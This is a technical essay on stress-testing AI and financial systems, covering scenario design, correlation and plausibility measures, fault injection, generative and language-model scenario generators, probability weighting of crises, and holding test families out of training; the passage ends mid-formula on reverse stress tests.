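A small economic model calculates several other variables from the path of unemployment. Okun's law, which links unemployment to output, gives a 4.6% fall in GDP. The Phillips curve links a weak economy to low inflation, which drops from 2.8% to 1%. The Taylor rule then sets short-term interest rates based on inflation and economic weakness, and they fall from 3.7% to 0.1%.

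The choice of model can make two scenarios with the same peak unemployment differ a lot in severity. Unemployment also reached 10% in the 2025 scenario, but GDP fell by 7.8% (Federal Reserve, 2026). That is about 1.3% of GDP for each added point of unemployment, compared with 0.8% in the 2026 scenario. The Fed attributes the difference to its new model and different starting conditions.

Banks with large trading operations also face a sudden market shock covering more than 20,000 prices and rates. The Federal Reserve's *Review of Comments and Summary of Changes* (2026) explains that staff set a few primary shocks using percentiles of historical data, then use statistical models to work out the rest within each asset class. Historical correlations between the primary shocks link the classes.

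In the draft version, oil prices rose by 77% while the extra interest on medium-grade corporate bonds rose by 3.5 percentage points. One commenter objected that such shocks had never happened together. The Fed cut the oil shock to 27.9%, because oil had risen by more than 20% in the 2007–2009 crisis while the extra interest on the bonds rose by a similar amount. It didn't accept that every combination needs a precedent, since a future crisis could combine events that have never coincided. That seems right, but it leaves the choice of combinations largely to judgement.

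The recession and the market shock also contradict each other. Interest rates fall in the recession but rise sharply in the market shock because investors expect inflation. The Fed can use both because it treats the market shock as an add-on and calculates its losses separately. But if an AI agent manages a bank's investments and reads all the data together, its tester would have to run the recession and the market shock as two scenarios.

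Testers also have to translate an economic scenario into the inputs an AI system receives. The Fed's 28 variables don't include card payments, so testing the hypothetical payment system would require a second model of how people shop when unemployment is 10%. Such links can be hard to estimate. Soleimani (2025), in *LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline*, tried to measure how US growth, inflation and interest rates affect markets, using 43 quarters of data. The only significant result had the wrong sign, linking faster growth to lower share returns, so Soleimani had to assume a figure instead.

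### Why a shock to one variable must move the others

Suppose a tester wants to simulate a collapse in travel spending. Restaurant spending usually falls at the same time, so leaving it unchanged would create an implausible scenario in which people stop travelling but eat out as much as ever.

Suppose the two variables, A and B, are each measured in standard deviations from their normal levels and have a correlation of 0.8. If A falls by 3, the expected fall in B is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 around that value.

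The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how unusual a combination is, given how the variables normally move together. For these two variables:

distance² = A² + ((B − 0.8A) ÷ 0.6)²

The first term measures how extreme A is, and the second measures how far B is from the value that A implies. If A falls by 3 and B stays at zero, the distance is √(9 + 16) = 5.

| A | B | Distance | Combined fall |
|---|---|---|---|
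| −3 | −2.4 | 3 | 5.4 |
| −3 | −3 | 3.16 | 6 |
| −3 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| −3 | +3 | 9.49 | 0 |

If the loss equals the combined fall, leaving B unchanged reduces the loss from 5.4 to 3 and makes the scenario less plausible. Lowering B to −3 increases the loss to 6 and hardly affects plausibility.

Some systems do worse when only some inputs fall than when all of them fall together. A fraud model that compares travel spending with restaurant spending might handle (−3, −2.4) well but fail on (−3, 0), because the two never moved apart in its training data. A tester can include such a combination, but should record that it's much less likely.

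With more variables, the calculation uses their covariance matrix Σ, which holds every variance and covariance. If **x** is the scenario and **μ** the vector of normal values:

distance = √((**x** − **μ**)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (**x** − **μ**))

To fill in the variables that the tester has not set, label the chosen ones 1 and the rest 2. The expected values of the rest are:

**μ**₂ + Σ₂₁Σ₁₁⁻¹(**x**₁ − **μ**₁)

In 2009, Thomas Breuer and colleagues proposed that a stress scenario should be plausible, severe, and useful in suggesting how to reduce the risk. They measured plausibility by Mahalanobis distance. A tester can set a maximum distance and search within it for the worst loss.

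That maximum must depend on the number of variables. If the variables follow a bell curve, a distance above 3 occurs on about 1% of days with two variables, but on 53% of days with ten. A limit of 3 would therefore reject most ordinary days in the ten-variable system.

Correlations can also rise in a crisis. If the correlation is 0.95 instead of 0.8, the expected fall in B is 2.85, and the distance of (−3, 0) rises from 5 to 9.6. Estimating the correlations from past crises would help, but there are few crisis days to use.

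### Moving inputs by a measured amount

Changing a single input still helps show what the system is sensitive to. The tester could raise the share of online purchases by five percentage points at a time until the payment system breaches its limit. Since nothing else has changed, the tester can attribute the breach to the higher share of online purchases.

A more refined method is to move a whole pattern of inputs together. *Machine Learning Based Stress Testing Framework for Indian Financial Market Portfolios* (G, Ali and Chakrabarty, 2025) does this for 25 Indian shares, using principal component analysis to find the patterns that account for most of the shares' movements. The first pattern might be the whole market rising or falling together. Moving that pattern by two standard deviations moves every share in its usual proportion, which preserves the normal correlations without anyone setting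 25 numbers.

These shocks are rather mild. If the patterns follow a bell curve, any given pattern moves by two standard deviations or more about one day in 22. G and colleagues also move five patterns together, by 2, −1.5, 1, 0.5 and −0.5 standard deviations. Since the patterns are uncorrelated, the Mahalanobis distance of this combined move is the square root of the sum of squares, which is 2.78. A combination at least that unusual would occur about one day in six.

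The size of the shock also depends on the previous 252 trading days, so the measured increase in risk was largest in turbulent periods such as 2008 and the pandemic. As with rescaled historical shocks, the tester needs to set a minimum shock size to keep the test severe in calm years.

### Breaking tools and data

A shock can also hit the infrastructure around an AI system. In *fault injection*, the tester deliberately breaks part of that infrastructure to see how the system responds. Netflix popularized the practice with Chaos Monkey, a program that shut down the company's own servers at random so that its engineers would build services that could keep running when servers failed.

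Demand for this kind of testing is growing as companies use AI to write more of their software. The Information's *Why AI-Written Software Needs a Flight Simulator* reports interest in products that simulate network problems and other disasters, including attacks by rogue AIs.

One approach is deterministic simulation. The simulator uses a single starting number, called a seed, to control everything that normally varies between runs, such as the clock, the order of messages and the random numbers. If a failure appears once in a million runs, an engineer can repeat it exactly by reusing that run's seed. Many language models run on the servers of outside providers, who don't offer this control, so the tester may have to save the model's replies and reuse them.

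The table gives some faults for the payment system and for an AI agent that answers a bank's customers.

| Fault | How to inject it | What the system should do |
|---|---|---|
| Late data | Hold back purchase records for 30 minutes | Notice the gap and raise an alarm |
| Corrupted data | Send amounts in pence instead of pounds | Reject the batch |
| Failed tool | Return an error when the agent looks up an account | Try again, then say it couldn't check |
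| False success | Confirm a refund that never went through | Check the balance before telling the customer |

Faults that produce no error message are often the most dangerous. Suppose the payment system blocks any card with more than eight purchases in an hour, and a thief makes 12 evenly spaced purchases in that time. If the records arrive 30 minutes late, the system counts only about six and approves all 12, while every component appears to be working.

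To measure the effect of a fault, the tester runs the same payments with and without it. But testing faults separately from shocks can miss a breach of the 5% limit on wrongly blocked payments. Suppose late data raises the rate from 1% to 1.2%, and a surge in online shopping raises it from 1% to 4%. Adding the two effects predicts 4.2%, which is within the limit. The real figure when both happen together could be 9% if the system treats old records as a sudden change in each customer's habits.

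Faults can combine in too many ways to test them all. Ten faults give 45 pairs and 120 sets of three, before considering when each one starts. The tester can begin with the faults that the shock would probably cause. A surge in payments slows data feeds and overloads account lookups, so those faults belong in a surge scenario. By the same reasoning, a scenario in which travel collapses should include lower restaurant spending.

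### Generative models and the tail

A generative model learns patterns from recorded data and produces new examples. If it imitates the data well, most of those examples are ordinary days. According to AIhub, the researchers Bhatia, Jain and Hooi set themselves the harder task of generating realistic samples at any chosen level of extremeness.

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one neural network produces examples and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Tail-GAN, which Rama Cont and colleagues introduced in 2022, instead evaluates simulated prices by the losses they would cause to a set of trading strategies. It compares the value-at-risk and the average loss beyond it with those in the real data, so errors in the tail count for much more. A good test is to repeat the comparison with strategies that were not used in training. The model still has only the few extreme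 days in the historical record to learn from.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data, and it generates new examples by starting with pure noise and removing it step by step. *Diffusion-Augmented Reinforcement Learning for Robust Portfolio Optimization under Stress Scenarios* (Choudhary, Orra and Thakur, 2025) used one to create stock market crashes of a chosen intensity, then trained a trading agent on them. From January 2024 to July 2025, the agent earned 59.5%, compared with 49.4% for a version trained without the crashes. Its worst fall was also smaller, at 15.8% instead of 20.3%.

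This is weak evidence that the crashes were realistic, because Choudhary and colleagues didn't test that directly and the agents traded through only one stretch of history. The researchers describe the 2025 tariff crisis as unseen, but they also list 2025 among the periods whose patterns helped the agent prepare.

**Stretching the data towards the tail.** *Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations* (Deo, 2026) starts from the mathematical result that when a rare, large loss occurs, it usually happens in one of the most likely ways it could. In the two-variable example above, many pairs give a combined fall of 5.4, but the most likely is (−2.7, −2.7), with a distance of 2.85. As the losses get larger, the pairs that produce them cluster more closely around equal falls in the two variables.

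Deo's method takes recorded values of the risk factors, scaled so that higher is worse, and makes each one more extreme:

new *zⱼ* = *zⱼ* × *s*^*kⱼ*, where *kⱼ* = log(1 + *zⱼ*) ÷ the largest log(1 + *zᵢ*)

The largest factor grows by the full multiple *s*, and the smaller ones grow by less. With *s* = 2, the pair (9, 2) becomes (18, 2.8), whereas doubling both would give (18, 4). The tester then keeps the samples whose losses exceed the chosen threshold. Deo used the smallest *s* that left about 50 samples.

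Deo tested this on simulated networks of insurers and banks, using a million draws as the reference for the tail. With at most 1,000 samples, the method reproduced losses beyond the 99.9th percentile fairly accurately, along with how many institutions were in trouble and how concentrated the losses were. A standard alternative, the Gaussian copula, had the correct distribution for each factor but the wrong dependence between factors. In the insurance network, it produced no losses above that threshold in 100,000 samples.

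The comparison is a reason not to rely on the Mahalanobis distance alone, since a model can match ordinary correlations and still get the tail wrong. Deo's method assumes that the pattern visible in the data continues further out. It can't discover a new mechanism, such as a type of fraud that becomes profitable only in a crisis.

### Generating extremes absent from the training data

The method in *Extreme Event Aware (η-) Learning* (Chang and Sapsis, 2025) can generate thousands of versions of a once-in-a-century storm, according to the August 2026 MIT News article *Generating scenarios for extreme events, without extreme data* (Chu, 2026).

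Chang and Sapsis's main test used 25 years of US rainfall. They wanted a model that could turn coarse rainfall maps into detailed ones, but gave it matching pairs of maps for only the first six months. They also gave it statistics on how often each day's highest rainfall reached different levels, taken from all 25 years. The training minimizes:

error on the known maps + *λ* × distance between the generated and given distributions of daily maximum rainfall

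The weight *λ* sets the balance between the two. The distance is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. Without the second term, the model mostly missed the extreme rainfall. Adding it made the distribution of daily maximums closely match the real one, but raised the average error on the maps by 8%.

So the model had no maps of extreme storms, but it had information about how extreme the rain could get. A bank could be in a similar position if it had industry figures on the worst days for fraud but payment records from only a few quiet months.

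However, the statistics don't determine what an extreme event looks like. In a simpler test, Chang and Sapsis trained the model 20 times to find a hidden peak that lay 2.86 units from the centre of a map. The locations it proposed had a standard deviation of 3.99 units, so they gave little indication of where the peak was. In one of the rainfall examples, the model generated a severe storm on a day that had none. Chang and Sapsis suggest treating the results as candidates to investigate with more detailed simulations.

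The tester has to assume a distribution for events beyond the 25-year record. When Chang and Sapsis tried one with a heavier tail, the model generated heavier rain, but they stress that this doesn't show such rain will occur. A claim that a generated storm is a "once-in-a-century" event is only as reliable as the statistics that went into the model.

Car companies face the same problem with driving *world models*, which generate what a vehicle's sensors would detect as it moves through an imagined scene. In February 2026 Waymo introduced one built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. It can produce camera images and matching laser measurements of things Waymo's cars have almost never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. A stress test needs accurate measurements as well as convincing video. If the laser measurements put the elephant two metres too far away, the car may brake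 late even though its driving software is working correctly. One useful check is to recreate recorded drives in the world model and see whether the driving software makes the same decisions.

### Scenarios written by language models

Language models can write a detailed crisis scenario in seconds, but they are less reliable at setting its severity. In August 2026, Soleimani used two fairly small models to write recession scenarios for the G7 countries. Each prompt described a type of crisis and suggested a range for the fall in growth. In the main run, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna produced 838 usable scenarios out of 840.

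The prompts mostly determined how severe the scenarios were. In GPT-5.6-luna's scenarios, mild, severe and systemic crises lowered growth by an average of 2.0, 4.0 and 6.3 percentage points, respectively. Each average was within 0.2 points of the middle of the range suggested in the prompt, despite an instruction not to default to the middle. When Soleimani removed the ranges, the recessions became 1.6 points milder.

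The differences between countries were also misleading. The model gave every country a fairly similar recession, but the average shock was 4.10 points for the United States and 3.51 for Italy. The United States had the larger shock because the International Monetary Fund had forecast faster growth there, so a similar recession fell further short of the forecast.

The other model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, often got its arithmetic wrong. Soleimani had the models report both the new level and the change from the forecast, and Llama's two figures were inconsistent in 90% of cases. For example, if a forecast of 2% growth becomes a fall of 1%, the change should be −3 points. A tester can catch such errors with one subtraction, but would miss them by reading only the story. Recessions that sounded worse in the stories were only slightly more likely to be deeper in the numbers.

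Larger models may do better, but for now it makes sense to divide the work. The tester sets the size of the shock and fills in the related variables, and the language model writes the story and suggests which industries would suffer. To test a bank's customer service agent, the model could also write the messages that thousands of worried customers would send during a bank run. The tester should save these scenarios, because asking again gives different ones. Soleimani's repeat run produced different individual scenarios, though the average risk measures were almost identical.

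### Checking that a scenario is realistic

Simple rules can remove impossible scenarios. Soleimani's rules rejected, for example, growth or contraction above 10% and some contradictory combinations. They removed 11.4% of Llama's scenarios but only 0.2% of GPT-5.6-luna's. Soleimani points out that passing these rules shows that a scenario is well formed but doesn't show that an economist would believe it.

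Strict rules can also remove the cases that matter. When a thief copies a card, payments can appear in London and Tokyo five minutes apart. A rule that deletes such cards may seem safe, but it would leave the test without one of the clearest signs of fraud.

A stronger check compares generated and real data on something the model wasn't trained to match, because a model that does well on its training measure may still do poorly on others. Chang and Sapsis trained their model to match only the highest rainfall on each map, then looked at two other measures. Their model was better than the ordinary model at reproducing the average rainfall above a high threshold, but at lower thresholds it was worse at reproducing how much of the total rain fell in the wettest places.

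Testers can also train a classifier to tell real examples from generated ones. If it does no better than chance, the generated examples are realistic overall, but the extreme ones may still be unrealistic. For example, if only 20 days in 10,000 are crises, a classifier that spots every fake crisis and guesses on the other days will be right just 50.1% of the time. Testers should therefore repeat the check using only severe days.

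If there are too few severe days for that, the tester can withhold a past crisis from the generator and see whether it produces anything similar. For the payment system, this would mean training the generator on data up to 2019 and checking whether any of its scenarios resemble March 2020. One success is only weak evidence that the generator works, but if it can't produce anything close to a real crisis, the tester shouldn't trust it much to generate new ones.

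The real data may be wrong too. *Global spatio-temporal downscaling of ERA5 precipitation through generative AI* (2024) tested a rainfall generator in three countries. The generator produced heavy rain too rarely in the United States and Australia and too often in Germany, in line with errors in the weather data it started from. Chang and Sapsis used a related dataset as their reference, so results that closely match it may not match real rain as closely.

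### Finding out whether the generator or the system is at fault

When a system fails on a generated scenario, the tester needs to know whether the shock caused the failure or some quirk of the artificial data did. The best way to find out is to generate imitations of days for which real records exist. Suppose the payment system wrongly blocks these shares of genuine payments:

| Payments | Real records | Generated version |
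|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 1.0% | 3.4% |
| March 2020 | 4.1% | 6.6% |
| New, more severe shock | None exist | 7.2% |

The test does not show whether the new shock would breach the 5% limit. The result is 7.2%, but the generated data add about 2.5 points even on days when the real answer is known. Subtracting that leaves about 4.7%, which is just below the limit but cannot be called a pass, since the error might be different for a more severe shock. The tester should fix the generator and run the test again.

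To find the quirk, the tester can change one suspicious detail at a time. For example, every generated payment might take place exactly on the minute, which the system treats as a sign of automated fraud. If the failure disappears when the times are realistic, the generator probably caused it. Real payments might still trigger the same failure, for instance if a shop sends its payments in batches, so the tester should check whether this ever happens before dismissing the result.

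The tester can also build the same shock from real payments. If the scenario doubles online shopping and halves travel, the tester can sample more of the recorded online purchases and fewer of the travel ones. A failure that appears in both versions is much more likely to come from the system than from the test data. This won't work for shocks that involve a new kind of payment, because there are no records to sample.

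The generator can also make a system look safer than it is. If its crises are too smooth, the system may pass the test but fail in a real crisis. To check for this, the tester can run the same scenarios on a deliberately damaged copy of the system, such as one that ignores the last 30 minutes of purchases. If the damaged copy also passes, the scenarios are too easy to reveal that kind of fault, and the original system's pass is only weak evidence that it lacks the fault.

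## Combining past and synthetic shocks in one test

Recorded crises are scarce, so testers can supplement them with generated ones, which are plentiful but may be unrealistic. A tester can combine the two by adding an artificial shock to a recorded period, applying past shocks from different times at once, or weighting each kind of scenario in one overall result.

### Grafting a shock onto a recorded period

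Grafting applies a synthetic shock to a recording of real use. The tester controls the shock, and the recording supplies details that generators often get wrong, such as the habits of individual customers.

Zhao, Xu and Xue (2026), in *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing*, propose this for models that forecast quantities such as electricity demand. Each test starts with a recorded input *X* and the later values *Y* that the model should predict. A "failure operator" *φ* changes the input according to a list of settings *Θ*, such as the size and duration of the shock:

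stressed input = *φ*(*X*; *Θ*)

The tester then reports the average error separately for each *Θ*. The settings have to be quantities an expert in the field would recognise, and increasing them should make the test predictably harder. They should also describe how the shock works, and it should be possible to combine them with one another.

To test the hypothetical payment system, the tester could take the records of an ordinary week and change shop purchases to online ones until the odds of buying online have risen by a chosen factor. Zhao and colleagues want testers to vary changes in the world separately from faults in the data, so the tester runs each surge in online buying twice, once with records arriving on time and once with them arriving late. The table gives the share of genuine payments that the system blocks.

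| Odds of buying online | Records on time | Records 30 minutes late |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| × 1.5 | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| × 2 | 2.4% | 4.1% |
| × 3 | 4.0% | 9.0% |

The system stays within the 5% limit even in the largest surge if its records are on time, but if they are late, it exceeds the limit once the odds have somewhere between doubled and tripled. The average of all eight results is 3.2%, so the system would have passed if judged on the average alone.

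The tester should repeat this on several recorded weeks, because a surge that is harmless in February might cause a breach during the December shopping peak.

When the inputs change, the correct answers sometimes have to change too. A genuine payment is still genuine if its record arrives late. But if shoppers move online, some thieves will too, and the tester has to decide how many. If a surge in electricity demand continues into the period a model is forecasting, the correct forecast will be higher.

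Zhao and colleagues also see grafting as a defence against models that have memorised public test data, since a model may have seen the recording but not the shock. This only partly works, because when the shock corrupts the inputs but doesn't change the correct answers, a model that remembers the recording can still reproduce those answers. The proposal includes no experiments, so it doesn't show how much this matters.

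### Joining shocks that happened separately

When Winter Storm Uri hit Texas in February 2021, demand for heating reached a record, power plants froze, and groups of sensors failed. Millions of people lost power, some for days. Zhao and colleagues use the storm as an example of a compound shock, in which a forecasting model could fail even after passing a separate test for each part.

A payment company could combine the shopping changes of March 2020 with a theft of card numbers from another year. The tester can measure how each event differed from the normal weeks before it, then apply both changes to the same recorded weeks. This avoids doubling the number of purchases, which would happen if the two sets of payments were merged. Stolen cards may do more damage on the first day of a shopping shift than a month later, when the system has adjusted, so the tester can try several gaps between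 the two events.

The chance of two shocks coinciding depends on whether one makes the other more likely. Suppose a major shopping shift is under way on 1.1% of days and a wave of new fraud on 0.5%. If the two are unrelated, they coincide on 0.0055% of days, or about one day in 50 years. But if there is also a fraud wave on one in eleven of the days with a shopping shift, they coincide on 0.1% of days, about 18 times as often.

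Rebonato and Denev (2011), in *Coherent Asset Allocation and Diversification in the Presence of Stress Events*, calculate such probabilities with a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. For each event, an expert estimates how likely it is given its direct causes. In their made-up example, a sharp fall in government bonds has a probability of 4% and a fall in shares 7%. If these were unrelated, the probability of both would be 0.28%. They assume that shares have a 50% chance of falling if bonds fall, which raises that probability to 2%.

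The diagram also reduces the number of estimates. The example has four events and so 16 possible combinations, but the expert supplies only eight numbers.

### Berkowitz's mixture

Berkowitz objected to stress scenarios without probabilities because managers can't act on them. A scenario might bankrupt a bank but be too unlikely to worry about. Berkowitz had heard that some firms generally ignored their stress tests for this reason.

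Berkowitz describes four kinds of stress. The payment examples are new.

| Kind of stress | Payment example |
|---|---|
| A shock that is more likely than past data suggest | Pandemics become more frequent |
| A shock that has never happened | Every bank has to replace its cards in the same week |
| A pattern that breaks down in some conditions | Travel and restaurant spending stop moving together in a crisis |
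| A lasting change in how things work | A new payment method permanently replaces most card payments in shops |

All four amount to replacing the ordinary distribution of conditions, *f*, with a different one, *f*_stress. Berkowitz therefore proposes drawing from both:

- from *f* with probability 1 − *α*
- from *f*_stress with probability *α*

A computer can do this by picking a random number between 0 and 1. The computer draws an ordinary day if the number is below 1 − *α* and a stressed day otherwise. If there are several kinds of stress, each has its own probability. Every draw goes through the same model, so the bank gets a single forecast of its losses.

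The same method gives the payment system a single breach rate. The tester multiplies the breach rate for each kind of day by how often that kind of day occurs, then adds the results.

| Kind of day | Weight | Breach rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.9% | 0.1% | 0.099% |
| Crisis of a past type | 1% | 20% | 0.200% |
| Compound shock | 0.1% | 60% | 0.060% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **0.359%** |

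A daily breach rate of 0.359% means about 1.3 breaches a year. The two kinds of stress cover 1.1% of days but cause 72% of the breaches. The pass mark was one breach day in ten years, so the system has 13 times as many as allowed. Ordinary days alone would bring 3.6 breaches in ten years, which is still above the pass mark, so the developer can't fix the problem by preparing only for crises.

A thousand scenarios drawn at random in these proportions would include only about one compound shock, so it makes more sense to run several hundred of each kind and apply the weights afterwards.

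The yearly average can be misleading because crisis days tend to cluster. If 1% of days are crisis days, a decade has about 37 of them, perhaps all in one five-week crisis. At a breach rate of 20%, that crisis would cause about seven breaches, while most other years would have none.

To account for this clustering, Berkowitz suggests letting *α* depend on recent events:

*α* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = *a* + *b* × (yesterday's reading − its average)

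Suppose the reading is the share of purchases made online, measured in standard deviations. If *a* = −4.6 and *b* = 1.5, the chance of a crisis is 1% after an average day and 17% after a day two standard deviations above average. This is useful for deciding when to call in more analysts. To estimate breaches over ten years, the tester would have to average *α* over many simulated days.

### Who decides how likely a crisis is?

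The obvious objection is that *α* is subjective, since a compound shock that has never happened has no recorded frequency. Rebonato and Denev note that in 2009 the Basel Committee called estimating the probability of stress events in advance "problematic", because the statistical relationships behind such estimates tend to break down in a crisis.

Berkowitz replies that risk managers should be assigning these probabilities anyway. A manager who ignores a frightening result is presumably treating it as unlikely, and writing down a number lets others challenge it. This seems right. Berkowitz also argues that a bank can check the combined forecast against later results, but this is a weak check on *α*. If compound shocks occur independently on 0.1% of days, a year has a 69% chance of containing none. At 0.5% of days, the chance is still 16%, so one year without a shock is weak evidence about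 which figure is correct.

Testers can check what a model predicts for a given scenario more easily than they can check how likely that scenario is. *When Stress Tests Miss the Risk* (2026) points out that some scenario, usually a mild one, happens every day. A bank can go back one day, run its analysis on the market moves that followed, and compare the predicted profit or loss with the real one. This comparison doesn't test how likely the scenario was.

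*How to Escape the Statistical Purgatory of Stress Testing* (Rebonato, 2015) tries to make the probabilities easier to estimate. Most people would struggle to estimate the probability that a car will hit them tomorrow, but they could guess that, if one did, they would have a 40% to 60% chance of ending up in hospital. Similarly, a fraud analyst may have no idea how often compound shocks occur but be able to say how often a shopping shift would bring a wave of fraud.

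These estimates can be rough. Rebonato and Denev ask only whether an event might happen about once a year, once every few years, once a business cycle or once a century. The tester then varies each estimate to see whether it changes the result. Rebonato found that only a handful of estimates had much effect in a realistic network, so experts can concentrate on those.

The table shows how the payment result changes when the extra stress days replace ordinary ones.

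| Past-type crisis | Compound shock | Daily breach rate | Breaches a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.02% | 0.21% | 0.8 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.36% | 1.3 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.60% | 2.2 |
| 2% | 0.5% | 0.80% | 2.9 |

Rebonato thinks a stress test should at least show whether we should worry. Here, every row shows that we should. Even the lowest figure is about eight times the pass mark, so nobody needs to settle the argument about weights before fixing the system.

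The weights matter much more once the system is close to passing. Suppose the developer reduces the breach rates to 0.005% on ordinary days, 1% in past-type crises and 10% in compound shocks. With the original weights, the system has 0.9 breaches in ten years and passes. If compound shocks occur on 0.5% of days instead of 0.1%, it has 2.4 breaches and fails.

The system passes only if compound shocks occur on no more than about 0.12% of days, or one day in 800, and a rough guess is too imprecise to establish whether they do. The tester should report that threshold instead of a simple pass. The developer can also make the result less sensitive to the guess by cutting the breach rate in compound shocks from 10% to 2%, which would raise the threshold to about 0.6% of days.

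All these weights are for accidental shocks, since an attacker can choose when to cause one.

### Entropy pooling

Sometimes an expert has an opinion about one part of the distribution and none about the rest. Meucci (2008), in *Fully Flexible Views*, introduced *entropy pooling* to include such an opinion while changing everything else as little as possible. If the old weights are *pⱼ* and the new ones *qⱼ*, the method chooses the new weights that satisfy the opinion and minimise:

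Σ *qⱼ* ln(*qⱼ* ÷ *pⱼ*)

This sum is the *relative entropy*. It is zero if no weight changes and grows as the new weights move away from the old ones.

Suppose the payment company has records of 1,000 days, including four crisis days, and each day has a weight of 0.1%. An expert thinks crises should make up 1% of days instead of 0.4%. Entropy pooling raises the weight of each crisis day to 0.25% and lowers the weight of each of the other 996 days to 0.0994%, which gives a relative entropy of 0.0032. Giving all the extra weight to one crisis day would also satisfy the expert, but the relative entropy would be 0.0076. It would also add an assumption the expert didn't make, that future crises will mostly resemble that day.

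The expert can also give an opinion about an average, a median or a correlation, or say only that one quantity will be larger than another. If the expert isn't certain, the tester can blend the old and new weights:

final weight = (1 − *c*) × old weight + *c* × new weight

With *c* = 50%, crisis days make up 0.7% of the total. Meucci uses the same approach to combine several people's opinions, giving each a share of the final weights.

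Entropy pooling changes only the scenarios' weights, so the tester doesn't have to run them again. If the system breached on one crisis day and one other day, its breach rate rises from 0.2% under the old weights to 0.25% + 0.0994%, or about 0.35%, under the new ones. Reusing the runs helps when each one involves an expensive language model, and it lets a tester try hundreds of opinions in seconds.

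However, reweighting can't give any probability to a compound shock if none of the 1,000 days contains one. The tester has to add synthetic scenarios with a total weight of 0.1% and multiply the other weights by 0.999. That leaves 98.9% for ordinary days and almost exactly 1% for past-type crises, as in the payment example.

A test on four crisis days can only produce a breach rate of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. To estimate a rate such as 20%, the tester needs more scenarios, perhaps made by inserting those crises into data from other weeks.

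In *Scenario Synthesis and Macroeconomic Risk*, Adrian, Giannone and colleagues (2025) use related mathematics to check whether a set of scenarios misses any risks. They start with a baseline forecast and adjust it as little as possible to match each scenario. They then look for the mixture of these adjusted forecasts that most closely matches a separate statistical forecast. The mixture includes an artificial "backstop" scenario with a wide range of outcomes. If the backstop gets a large weight, the written scenarios probably miss some of the risks.

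Adrian and colleagues tested this on scenarios that Federal Reserve staff had prepared in December 2007, just before a severe recession. The most pessimistic scenario had the economy shrinking by 0.4% in 2008, while the statistical forecast gave a 10% chance of a fall of at least 1.7%. The backstop received a weight of about 30%, and they estimated that the set was 28% to 29% incomplete. For the December 2018 scenarios, the figure was about 9%.

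This method still depends on a subjective choice of statistical forecast. For 2018, the scenario of a recession caused by financial trouble received a weight of 4% with one forecast and at most 1% with another. The method is probably more useful for finding gaps than for estimating exactly how likely each scenario is.

### Counting each crisis once

When testers add crisis scenarios to a sample of past days, they can easily count the same risk twice. Suppose a tester labels all 1,000 recorded days "ordinary", including the four crisis days. The breach rate for "ordinary" days is then about 0.18% instead of 0.1%. Adding the separate crisis classes brings the total to 0.44% instead of the correct 0.36%.

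Rebonato and Denev avoided this by first removing extreme days from the ordinary data. They repeatedly took out the most unusual observation until the correlations among the rest became stable. This removed 160 of the 3,360 observations in their market data, or about 5%. They then added the exceptional events back as separate scenarios with their own probabilities.

Rebonato's *A Financially Justifiable and Practical Implementable Approach to Coherent Stress Testing* requires a model's results to return smoothly to normal as the probability of stress falls to zero, which gives a simple check for the mistake. In the payment example, setting both stress weights to zero should give exactly 0.1%. If it gives 0.18%, some crisis days are still in the ordinary group.

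An event can also fit more than one class. March 2020 brought both a shift in shopping and new fraud tactics, so it could count as a past-type crisis or a compound shock. The tester needs a rule that puts each day in only one class, and should write it before seeing which days the system fails.

Generated scenarios are especially easy to overcount because a computer can make so many. If the tester mixes 500 compound shocks with 1,000 recorded days and weights them equally, compound shocks make up a third of the test instead of 0.1%, and the measured breach rate is about 20%. The tester should first choose a weight for the whole class and then divide it among the scenarios. If the class has a weight of 0.1%, each of the 500 scenarios gets 0.0002%.

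Near-duplicate scenarios cause the same problem within a class. Adrian and colleagues left out three of the Fed's scenarios because their growth forecasts were identical to those of the baseline or another scenario.

### Keeping test scenarios out of training and repair

Developers want to use the scenarios a system failed to improve it, but a system trained on a scenario will usually do better on close copies of it. Withholding a random selection of scenarios for testing doesn't keep close copies of them out of the training data. Suppose the tester makes ten versions of March 2020, with surges of slightly different sizes, and randomly withholds about 20% of all scenarios. If one version is withheld, the chance that the other nine are too is only about one in two million, so the training data will almost certainly include a close copy of it.

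The tester should therefore withhold whole families of scenarios. A family includes everything made from the same past event and any generated scenarios based on the same story or template. Using a different generator for the final test also helps, since the system may have learned patterns specific to the first one.

Zhao and colleagues suggest a weaker separation, in which the benchmark's designers publish the settings but withhold some combinations of them. For example, a developer might train on surges and on late records but never see the two together. This is a good test of whether the system can handle a new combination of familiar problems, but it doesn't test how the system handles an unfamiliar problem, so a withheld family is still necessary.

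Suppose repairs reduce the breach rate in compound shocks from 60% to 5% for the families the developer used, but only to 45% for withheld families. The tester should use 45% in the weighted total, because the next real shock probably won't belong to a family the developer has seen.

A withheld family provides a fully reliable test only once. If the developer studies the system's failures on it to make repairs, the family has become part of development, and the next final test needs a new one. A company with only three past crises would soon run out. The developer of a small fraud model can train three versions, leaving out a different crisis each time, and test each version on the omitted crisis. Retraining a large language model three times would cost too much, so its testers have to save some crises for the final test and keep making new synthetic families.

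## Searching for the scenarios that break the system

A tester who writes 500 scenarios can still miss the one that breaks the system. In a search, the tester defines a breach, and a program looks for conditions that cause one, using each result to choose what to try next.

### Working back from a loss

Banks do this with reverse stress tests, which start from a loss the bank couldn't survive and look for what might cause it. For the hypothetical payment system, the test could start from a day on which the system blocks more than 5% of genuine payments.

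Many different scenarios can lead to the same loss. Sparviero and Viola (2025), in *Reverse Stress Testing for Multivariate Scenarios*, choose the one that best fits how markets have moved together in the past. In practice, their method starts from a fall in one asset and not from a loss on the whole portfolio. In one example, European shares fall by 30% over 63 trading days. The method first converts this into an equal daily fall:

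(1 − 0.30)^(1/63) − 1 ≈ −0.56%

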